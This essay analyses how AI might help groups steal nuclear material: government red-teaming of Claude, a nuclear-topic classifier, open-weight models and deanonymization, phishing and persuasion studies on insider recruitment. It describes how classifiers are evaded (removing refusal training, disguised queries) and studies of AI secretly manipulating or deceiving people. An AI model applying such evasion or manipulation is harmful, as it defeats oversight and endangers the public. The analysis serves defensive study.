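The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has long sections on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and the model's own behaviour, but no section on nuclear weapons. Three weeks later, the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again included a finding on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks. Anthropic may be leaving the nuclear tests to the government, or it may consider the nuclear danger smaller. The cards don't show which explanation is right.

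OpenAI (2026) announced in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale, for cybersecurity. Nuclear sites depend on computers as well as physical barriers, so this rating may be a better indicator of the risk that nuclear material is stolen than a score on reactor physics would be.

The US government is better placed to test for nuclear risk because its testers can use classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in April 2024. Its staff red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to draw dangerous answers from it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they worked in a top secret environment, and the findings were too sensitive to disclose. Briefly's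 *Anthropic Has a Plan* explains that the agency also tested later versions of Claude, using secure cloud servers that the Energy Department already maintained.

The secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the questions that a model answered too well would help people trying to build a bomb. But it means the public knows that the tests took place and almost nothing about what they found. The agency's later decision to help build a filter doesn't reveal much either. Its staff may have seen something alarming, or they may simply have thought the filter was an easy precaution.

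Testing of this kind also depends on good relations between the government and the company. Early in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology. The statement left open whether the nuclear tests would continue. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026).

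### A filter for nuclear conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They had to build it without the NNSA sharing secrets or Anthropic sharing its users' conversations.

According to Anthropic, after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, classified at a level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts on these prompts, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

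In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its verdicts were correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent.

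Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because real plotters are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 20 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 94.8 per cent of the malicious ones will find 19. If it also flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 500 or so will be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, there would be about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flag in six would be real. Reviewers could cope with 100 false alarms much more easily than 10,000, but a test with 80 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish between the two rates.

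Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found real conversations more complicated than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately worrying prompts, and a real plotter would have every reason to sound like a student or an engineer. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard for a company to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but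 its account gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

The classifier is also limited because it looks for conversations about developing nuclear weapons. A group trying to get nuclear material might ask an AI system to translate documents, research a company or draft friendly messages to a stranger without mentioning a weapon. The classifier is therefore likely to be most useful against people seeking help with design, but the hardest step is getting the material.

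### Models that anyone can download

A classifier works because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can read the conversations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see the conversations and so can't flag them, refuse service or tell the police. If the developer supplies a classifier with the model, the user can leave it switched off. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user with some skill can weaken this by training the model further. The developer can't recall copies once people have them, so any test for dangerous abilities has to take place before release.

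How much Anthropic's filter protects against misuse therefore depends on the alternatives. If an open-weight model is nearly as useful as Claude, a careful group can switch to it and avoid leaving a record with an American company. The filter may still catch people who are careless or don't know about the alternatives. It also matters more for tasks that only the best closed models can do, until an open-weight model catches up.

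Developers have one safeguard that remains in place when someone downloads a model's files. They can remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum cites work published by Britain's AI Security Institute on using this method to make open-weight models resistant to tampering. The Forum considers the method promising but treats its effectiveness as an open research question.

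Filtering training data seems better suited to biology, where a developer can try to leave out particular technical texts. With nuclear material, much of the worry is that a model will combine scattered facts that are individually harmless. A user can give the model those facts or let it search the web for them, in which case leaving them out of the training data makes little difference.

### Why nuclear tests are hard to build

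The Frontier Model Forum discussed testing for nuclear risk in workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025, and in January 2026 it published its reasons for thinking such testing is unusually hard. One reason is that much of what a tester would need to know about threats and weak points is sensitive or classified. Without that information, a private company struggles to work out how an AI system might contribute to an attack, design a realistic test, or decide what result should count as dangerous.

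Like Case Lackner and Kara, the Forum suggests that developers could partly avoid this problem by studying site security instead of weapon design. But details of how a site protects itself are often secret too, so developers would still have to deal with restricted information.

Models are also harder to test for nuclear risks than for biological or chemical ones. In biology and chemistry, testers can often identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself and check whether a model has it. They can also run trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI. The Forum finds it harder to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful apart from the threat to a real site, because the main obstacle is access to the material. It concludes that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than testing the models.

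This is a good argument for spending money on guards and computer security, but a weaker one for doing without model tests. A site's managers can only prepare for attackers whose abilities they understand, so if AI has made some attackers more capable, somebody has to measure by how much. The Forum sees substantial uncertainty over which further safeguards are necessary and whether AI companies or the nuclear industry should provide them.

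The lack of alarming published results is not very reassuring, because the NNSA would have kept secret a finding that Claude gave a dangerous amount of help, and would probably have kept secret a finding that it did not. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic publishes its results even when they are worrying. The best public reason for thinking that AI has not made a nuclear device easy to build is still the difficulty of getting fissile material, and that reason does not come from tests of AI.

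The Forum hopes to develop tests that use no sensitive information. It believes that the worrying abilities are much the same for other critical infrastructure, so a test could use an imaginary site. Two teams with similar experience could each plan how to defeat the site's security, one with an AI system and one without, and security professionals could compare the plans without knowing which team used AI. The results might not transfer perfectly to a real building, but they would measure how much AI helps with the step that matters most.

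## Can AI help a group find weakly protected material?

Before a group can steal fissile material, it has to choose where to try. Civil nuclear bodies publish a lot of information that might help it choose, partly because people living near nuclear plants want to know whether they are safe, and partly because licensing, environmental reviews and court cases leave public records. Regulators hold back the most sensitive details. The volume of the rest has also given some protection. According to Case Lackner and Kara, there is so much technical material that most human adversaries could not draw useful conclusions from it without a machine's help.

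A language model can read far more than a person can, and it may connect facts from different documents. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of how AI research agents give away secrets through their web searches, describes a "mosaic effect", in which small pieces of information reveal more together than each does alone. The worry is that a group without a nuclear engineer could use a model to compare sites and pick the one with the weakest protection.

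Knowing which site is weakest helps a group more when protection is more uneven. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten sites hold suitable material, and that a theft has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding at nine of them and a 5.5 per cent chance at the tenth. A group that chooses at random has a 1 per cent chance on average, the same as in the earlier example. A group that knows which site is weak has a 5.5 per cent chance, and its overall chance of a nuclear explosion rises from 0.126 per cent to about 0.69 per cent. Perfect help with fabrication gave a smaller gain. But if all ten sites were equally well guarded, knowing more about them would not help the group choose. Real groups also already favour places where they have contacts or speak the language, so AI would add less than in this example.

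### The Vienna workshops

The fullest public discussion of this problem took place in the 2025 workshops that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, held with the Frontier Model Forum. Case Lackner and Kara, who wrote up the results for the Center, describe two virtual meetings, in July and October, and consultations with experts in AI and in nuclear security. The Forum paid for the series, so AI companies funded a study of their own products' risks, though Case Lackner and Kara say the findings are independent.

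The participants considered theft of Category I material and sabotage that would release dangerous amounts of radiation. They looked at general-purpose models, including agents, but not at weaknesses in any AI systems that nuclear sites use. Their main concern was the civilian sector, which most of the public records cover. AI help with reading those records would therefore matter most for civilian material, which is mainly plutonium. Most of the world's highly enriched uranium is held by militaries, which publish much less about their stores.

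The workshops divided an attack into three phases: target selection, planning and skill building, and execution. Participants generally agreed that AI would help most with the first two, because both depend on gathering and processing information. They expected a model to help an attacker choose a weak target, and choose it faster, but not to create entirely new kinds of attack. They also thought a model might infer the contents of redacted passages, or learn about one site from what another of the same design had published. Models might also assist with execution, for example in a cyberattack, but at the highest-risk sites someone would probably still have to enter physically.

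Case Lackner and Kara accept that the extra help from the newest models is uncertain because, as some of the experts pointed out, rapid sifting was already possible before them. That lowers the estimate of what the latest release adds, but it gives little reason to worry less about the records. If older models could already sift them, their volume stopped giving much protection some time ago.

All of this is expert judgement. The participants did not report testing a model on a real or hypothetical site, and the Frontier Model Forum calls its list of worrying abilities preliminary.

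### Experiments on people and companies

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a model can identify a weakly guarded nuclear site, and the results of a realistic one would be dangerous to publish. The nearest evidence comes from privacy research, where testers ask models to infer facts that a text does not state. *Position* (2025), a review of research on privacy and language models, finds that only 5.8 per cent of published work deals with this kind of inference.

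In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. They turned each user's posts into a profile, removed the obvious identifiers and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might have needed hours. The agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would have noticed, so the main change was in cost. The nuclear equivalent would be a small group that could afford research that once took a team of analysts.

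A second experiment in the same study bears on the dissent in Vienna. The researchers matched Hacker News accounts to profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and set the system to answer only when it was very likely to be right. An older method without language models found 0.1 per cent of the matches. A system that used a model to summarise the profiles and then searched for similar ones found 4.4 per cent. Having a model also reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from judging the shortlist, a newer ability than sifting.

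These people were unusually easy to identify, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because they had never tried to hide. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) give an idea of how much this matters. They first looked for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released with identifying details removed, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They had no list of correct answers, so they may have missed some. They then generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had public web pages. The five best set-ups, two of which used open-weight models, identified between 47 and 48 per cent of these people.

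In Wen and Li's test, the models identified the right person more than 88 per cent of the time once a search result mentioned that person. They were very good at recognising a published answer, but a nuclear site's actual weaknesses may not be published anywhere. If they are not, better recognition would not help a model find them.

Companies are a closer comparison than individuals, because they too decide what to disclose. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) tested six systems, four of them language models, on 128 questions that a rival might ask about a company's private affairs. The systems worked from the public records of sixteen invented companies. For 56 of the questions, no system gave a correct answer about any company. Many of the correct answers to the other questions were guesses. Always giving the most common answer was right in 479 of 1,842 cases. For example, most companies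 are not about to be taken over, so answering that a company is not will usually be correct.

The same problem would arise with nuclear sites. A model that called every site well guarded might be right nearly every time but useless to a thief, who needs the rare exception. The thief would also struggle to tell whether the model had found evidence or guessed. Al Ameen checked correct answers that language models had supported with accurate quotations, and found that the quoted records established the answer in 65 per cent of cases for the best model and 3 per cent for the worst. A group can't easily check a claim about a guarded building, whereas someone looking for an online account's owner can often check a suggested name.

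None of the four models was among the strongest available. When Al Ameen added a sixth system, the number of questions that no system could answer fell from 61 to 56. Better models would probably reduce that number further, but not to zero if the records contain no evidence of some of the answers.

There is also some support for the idea that models can fill in redactions. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) masked names and other identifying details in biographies, court rulings and clinical notes, and had a system try to recover them with the help of background documents. It recovered up to 80 per cent of the masked details, and did better with more background. But in one of the four settings the background included the original text, so the 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well the system would recover secrets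 that nobody has published. When it had only general background, between 51 and 65 per cent of the masked details appeared anywhere in the documents it retrieved, and it had to guess the rest.

Using AI to work out where a photograph was taken would help a group less, because the locations of most civil nuclear sites are not secret. *GEO-Detective* (2025) reports that ordinary users can now locate photographs with an accuracy that once required expertise, although *GeoRC* (2026) finds it still unclear whether machines or human experts are better at it. A group would have much more trouble learning how well a site is protected.

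### Knowing where material is and reaching it

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials wanted to know whether maps and other location data on government websites would help terrorists. In a RAND Corporation study, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) distinguished the information an attacker needs to select a target from the information he needs to plan the attack. They found plenty of public information for selecting a target, but little of the detailed, current information about a site's layout, weak points and security that he would need for planning. He would be more likely to get that by watching the site or from someone who knew it.

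Baker and colleagues examined 629 federal datasets. Fewer than 6 per cent seemed potentially useful to an attacker, and none seemed essential. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that four were both useful and unavailable elsewhere, and that agencies had already withdrawn all four.

The study is more than twenty years old and covers everything from dams to airports, so it is only a rough guide to nuclear sites today. It also assessed the usefulness of each dataset separately, whereas the worry about AI is that several unimportant datasets might be revealing together. Its distinction still helps, because to be dangerous a model would have to infer the scarce facts about a site from the plentiful ones. The Vienna participants thought this possible. In the privacy experiments, models did something similar with facts about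 people, but far less reliably when there was little public information related to the answer.

Even a correct inference from a document may be out of date, because the operator may have changed the guards, locks or cameras since it was written. To find out, the group would have to watch the site or approach its staff, and either might attract attention. AI could still make the early work safer for the group, because reading documents exposes it less than visiting several sites would.

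A good plan might improve an intruder's chances at each layer of protection, but people would still have to carry it out and face the armed response. Protection is also graded by how useful the material is for a bomb, so a lightly guarded site will usually hold less useful material. The group would therefore be looking for a site where the rules had failed, and governments have good reason not to publish such failures.

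### Publishing less

If models can exploit public records, governments could publish less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already tried this. In a letter to a congressman, the NRC (2004) said it had shut its public website on 10 October 2001 and reviewed thousands of documents. Three years later it learned that its online library might still contain documents that could help terrorists. On 25 October 2004 it suspended public access to the whole library, because it had no immediate way to remove only the suspect part. According to Nextgov's *NRC library goes off-line* (2004), the library held hundreds of thousands of records, staff were adding about 200 a day, and the NRC would now withhold anything that could conceivably be useful to a terrorist.

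The NRC knew from the start that it could not make documents secret again. Its *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001), a notice to staff, acknowledged that the public could still find paper and microfiche copies elsewhere, but said the agency would no longer make them "conveniently available". That inconvenience was a real obstacle in 2001. Lermen and colleagues use the term "practical obscurity" for the similar protection people had online when finding them took too much work, and they argue that it no longer holds. Obscurity may still protect paper documents that nobody has scanned. But if copies of a document are already online, taking down the original will do little to keep it from a model.

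Controlling information works better before it is published. Al Ameen recounts a military case in which an enemy could anticipate a third of bombing missions from routine flight filings. After an audit and changes to the filings, the share fell to one in twenty.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Indiscriminately Denies Citizens Information*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, calls the closure of the NRC's website an overreaction and complains that people could no longer easily see the safety records of reactors in their own communities. Those records let residents challenge an operator, and outsiders who read them may notice a fault that the operator has missed. Baker and colleagues recommended weighing such losses against the expected gain in security before withholding anything. The NRC has since settled on a compromise. Its *Withholding of Sensitive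 Information* promises as much openness as possible, but the agency no longer routinely releases some kinds of information that used to be public.

Experts disagree about how much protection secrecy still offers. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They concluded that secrecy protects nuclear forces less than it once did, because commercial satellites, phones and data brokers reveal so much. Several of the specialists thought that transparency helps open societies in the long run. The specialists were talking mostly about states' arsenals, and a government that can't hide a missile base from a rival state may still be able to keep a guard schedule secret from a small group.

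Redaction is a compromise, but thorough redaction also removes a lot of harmless text. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well eleven language models could remove sensitive information from 514 essays and corporate and government emails. The most thorough attempt removed 80.9 per cent of the sensitive statements but kept only 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Simply masking words kept between 73 and 85 per cent of the harmless statements but removed only 36 to 52 per cent of the sensitive ones. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. For now, a regulator that redacted a safety report heavily enough to stop a model from inferring the sensitive details might leave residents with little useful information.

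Al Ameen had more success with making facts less precise. He replaced exact facts with true but broader ones, such as a range instead of a figure. This hid all but two of 188 planted facts from his own software, and he deleted those two. None of the four language models could then recover any of the facts. The method took 40 per cent less editing than deleting every fact. But he had planted each fact in only one place, and official records tend to give the same fact in several. A change can also be a clue. Al Ameen cites a retailer whose order numbers investors were using to estimate its sales. The company began skipping numbers, and the investigators noticed.

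Case Lackner and Kara want AI developers to stop their models from using public records to reconstruct sensitive information, such as the layout of a site. Wen and Li show how hard this might be. Telling models to protect privacy cut their success at identifying people from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent on a selected set of interviews, but in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it. A user of an open-weight model can also leave out such instructions. Case Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear side. Before releasing a new document, regulators could run these models on their own records to see what it would add to those already public.

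### Taking the material away

A site that holds no fissile material is not worth finding. In the ten-site example, removing the material from the weak site would leave nine where a theft has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding. A group with a perfect guide to the sites would then do no better than one choosing at random. Improving security at the weak site to match the others would have the same effect, but somebody would have to pay for the guards every year and keep checking that they were doing their job. Removal also works however good the models become, and it doesn't require withholding information from the public.

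Governments have already removed a lot of weapons-usable material, and fewer countries now have any. What remains will be harder to remove, because the owners mostly want to keep it. Nuclear-armed states will not give up the material in their weapons. Even unwanted material can stay where it is for political reasons, as happened when the American and Russian plans to dispose of surplus plutonium collapsed.

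Moving material is itself risky, because it has to leave a guarded building and travel, and the store that receives it must be better protected than the one it left. Putting more material in fewer places gives a group fewer targets, but makes a failure at any one of them more serious. These moves can also take years to arrange, while AI models improve in months, so it makes sense to start with the least secure sites. Governments should be better than any terrorist group at identifying these sites, because they can use inspection reports and security exercise results as well as the public record.

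## Can AI help recruit insiders or break through a site's security?

An insider can give a group access to nuclear material and knowledge of how a site is guarded today, neither of which public records can provide. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan think insiders were also responsible for the other cases, in which material disappeared without anyone noticing. *Insider Threats to Nuclear Security* (Bunn, 2023) says "nearly all" instead of all.

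These cases show that insiders steal, but not that a terrorist group can recruit one. Leonid Smirnov, who stole highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, was a trusted, longtime employee who acted alone and had no buyer. A group would have to come across someone like him at the right moment, or persuade an employee who had never thought of stealing.

The sabotage at Doel 4 is the best-known recent insider case. On 5 August 2014 someone deliberately opened a valve, draining about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine system. The plant shut down automatically, and regulators soon suspected a worker, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The reactor stayed off until the end of the year. The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* reports that repairs cost more than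 €100 million. Prosecutors said the culprit must have been an employee or subcontractor of the energy company Engie, with access to the technical area. In early 2016 they had not ruled out terrorism or revenge.

Investigators couldn't identify the saboteur, even with a limited pool of suspects and plenty of evidence about how the sabotage was done. The National Academies note that the Belgian regulator then added new requirements to guard against insiders. But a thief, unlike the saboteur, would have to carry material out of the building.

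Instead of recruiting an insider, a group can also have one of its own members take a job. Ethan Melzer, a follower of a neo-Nazi group called the Order of Nine Angles, joined the US Army to advance its aims, according to Roecker. He then passed on classified details about the base where his unit was going, and a court sentenced him to 45 years in prison. AI persuasion would have added nothing, because Melzer was already convinced.

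Recruiting a stranger takes more work. The group has to identify a suitable person, make contact, build trust and then get that person to commit a serious crime. Experiments on AI cover the first three stages fairly well but barely cover the last.

### Identifying and contacting someone

Language models can already profile a named person cheaply, as the experiments on anonymous accounts showed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* that their automated tool produced accurate profiles in 88 per cent of cases. Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for one recipient. These profiles cover a person's job and interests. A recruiter would most want to know whether the person is angry, in debt or sympathetic to the cause, but nobody in these experiments tried to find that out.

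Groups have managed this stage without AI. Belgian police discovered that people connected to the Islamic State had secretly watched a senior nuclear official whose work involved sites with highly enriched uranium. Some groups let sympathisers come to them. The National Academies report that The Base, a neo-Nazi organisation, asked about military, scientific and engineering training on its online application form.

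The best evidence on whether AI can help make contact with insiders comes from phishing tests, and two recent tests produced different results on how good AI is. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups. Generic messages got 12 per cent of recipients to click on a link, while messages written by human experts and fully automated AI messages each got 54 per cent. Having a person help the AI raised the figure only to 56 per cent.

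*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger test, run as part of a university's security training. The researchers emailed 7,741 people, who did not know which messages were tests. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for emails personalised by an AI, which cost about three cents each, and 24.2 per cent for emails personalised by hand.

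Czybik and colleagues' study is larger and closer to real life, but its results probably understate what AI can do in late 2026, because they used open-weight models on their own computers and did not try to get the best out of them. Heiding's groups had only about 25 people each, so a real gap between AI and human experts could easily have gone unnoticed. Both studies support the view that AI makes personalized messages cheap to produce, but whether it writes them as well as a skilled person is less certain.

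A click is also a poor measure of recruitment. People who click on a phishing link think they are doing something ordinary, whereas someone who removes nuclear material from a guarded store will nearly always know it is a crime. Phishing results are therefore evidence about the chance of getting a reply or getting into a computer network, but very weak evidence about the chance of finding an accomplice.

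Sending many messages also helps a terrorist group less than it helps a swindler, who can ignore most reports and move on to the next victim, because a single report can end a terrorist plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one approach in 1,000 produces a recruit and one in 50 produces a report to the authorities that ends the plot. A group that can approach only one person has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. AI might let it approach hundreds, but its chance of finding a recruit before somebody reports it can't rise above about 5 per cent, however many people it approaches. That limit would rise to about 9 per cent if AI made each approach twice as persuasive, and fall to about 0.5 per cent if the site trained its staff so well that one approach in five led to a report.

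### Building trust

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a long deception. It studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending people online before pressing them to make a fraudulent investment. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged text messages for seven days with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI system. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent agreed when the AI asked, against 18 per cent when the human did. The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human.

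Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and among the remaining 22, those percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. The two partners recommended different apps, which may have affected the result, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not professional criminals. Still, the AI kept up a false identity for a week and did at least as well as the humans, using models that are now old.

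Persuading someone in a single conversation is a different skill, and the evidence that AI can do it is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Fifty-six elite debaters, all semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, moved it by about 8 points after eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching did not help the debaters significantly. Of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, none was reliably above the AI's.

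The AI seems to have won because it wrote more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. An AI recruiter posing as a human friend would have to write like one, so it would lose much of this advantage. It might still be as persuasive as a champion debater, which most terrorist groups don't have, and it could hold many conversations at once.

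The effect also faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A recruiter could keep the conversation going, but each further message gives the employee another chance to become suspicious or tell somebody.

### From agreement to a crime

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Providing information was the best way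 to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If that pattern carries over to crime, AI would be more useful for pushing a sympathiser to act than for converting a loyal employee, and the danger would depend on how many sympathisers already work with nuclear material. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk. Donating in the persuasion experiments was similarly quick and safe, because people could give away part of a £1 bonus. On average, the AI increased gifts by 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

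Someone about to commit a crime may also need to feel that it is justified. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed immoral acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgement. When it argued for leniency, their ratings of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were still lower two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made small talk, so they may not have noticed its influence.

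The sample was small and young. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time, so it may not have caused the whole shift. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled this out. People still judged the acts clearly wrong after the chatbot had pushed them. The acts were also offences like promoting an incompetent relative, and participants only had to rate them, not carry them out.

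None of these experiments measured willingness to steal nuclear material, and no ethics board would approve one that did. How professional criminals use AI may be a better guide. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from scam operations, mostly trafficked workers. All 34 of those they asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said that workers used ChatGPT every day. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, the stages that AI could most easily take over. But everyone said that senior specialists handled the last stage, when the victim hands over a large sum, because it requires improvisation and a mistake wastes weeks of work.

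A terrorist group would have even more reason to be careful at that point. It might have only one possible recruit, and that recruit would face prison or death instead of a financial loss. The group would probably want a trusted person to take over, and the AI's advantages in speed and number would then matter little.

### Breaking in through a network

Deceptive messages are more directly useful for breaking into computers than for changing people's loyalties, because one employee's mistake can let an attacker into a network. AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra the highest cybersecurity rating on its scale. In 2025, the company had reserved that rating for models that could find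 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

Open-weight models are likely to catch up, so a nuclear operator should assume that an attacker with little technical skill will soon be able to carry out hacks that once required a specialist team. How much that would help with a theft depends on what the attacker can reach.

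Nuclear sites keep their most critical control systems on isolated networks with no internet connection, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the barriers that delay an attack. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Russian officials accused of hacking the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. The hackers got into the company's business network, which had no direct connection to the equipment that runs the reactor, and no sabotage resulted. This is only one case, and nobody outside knows whether the hackers wanted to do more.

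Isolating a site's computers does not always stop a determined state. The Stuxnet software, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged equipment at an Iranian enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet. It took intelligence services years of work, and AI may reduce the technical part of that effort. But Stuxnet could not have removed any uranium. Much of what Roecker fears from AI, such as drones attacking safety systems or hackers disrupting them, is also closer to sabotage than to theft.

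Fissile material is kept in locked storage, so someone still has to go in and take it. Case Lackner and Kara worry about a combined attack, in which a cyberattack helps the people going in, for instance by weakening intruder detection systems or feeding false data to staff. Armed guards need time to arrive, so even a short delay in detection could matter a good deal.

Stealing a file might help an attacker more than disabling an alarm. A hacker who got into an office network might find current security details that public records leave out, without touching the isolated systems. The hacker might also find staff records, which would help recruit insiders. Isolating the reactor controls does little to protect such files if the operator keeps them on an ordinary network.

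Combining digital and physical attacks adds difficulties, because both parts have to work at the same moment and a sudden system failure may alert the guards. Better hacking probably helps most when the group already has an insider, who could confirm whether the stolen information was still correct.

### Vetting, paired staff and inventories

Most of what we know about insider defences comes from cases in which they failed, because people rarely write case histories about successes, such as turning down a job applicant who posed a risk. This makes the defences look worse than they are.

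Vetting still has limits. Smirnov became a thief only after years of loyal service. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Since 2017 a US executive order has required continuous vetting of people with access to classified information, which should catch some people who change after they are hired. Other reforms have been slow. In 2021 the Defense Department made six recommendations on extremism in its ranks, and by May 2023 it had carried out only the one on training, according to the National Academies.

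Guards need vetting as much as anyone, and hiring more of them doesn't automatically make a site safer. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Colleagues often notice what a background check misses, but managers may not act on their warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and all his formal evaluations were positive. In the invented recruitment example, training staff to report approaches cut the group's chances to a tenth, but that benefit disappears if managers ignore the reports.

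Training people to recognise manipulation looks less promising. Participants in the Hackenburg experiments could hardly tell an AI's false claims from its true ones, and Teng's participants didn't seem to notice that they were being steered. Staff could more easily follow a rule to report any unexpected contact who asks about their work, because they wouldn't have to judge whether the contact was honest or even human. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members worked on the university study, recommends using personalised messages in phishing training. It also advises organisations to assume that some accounts will still be compromised and to limit the damage in advance.

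Software might detect some approaches that people miss, and Case Lackner and Kara recommend AI tools that look for phishing emails. But when Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used safety filters on their scam conversations, the filters flagged none of them. Each message looked like ordinary friendliness. Employers also usually couldn't see an employee's private conversations. Monitoring what employees do at work is more practical, but real plotters are so rare that most alarms would be false. Staff who feel spied on may also become resentful, and resentment is one of the signs the monitoring is supposed to detect.

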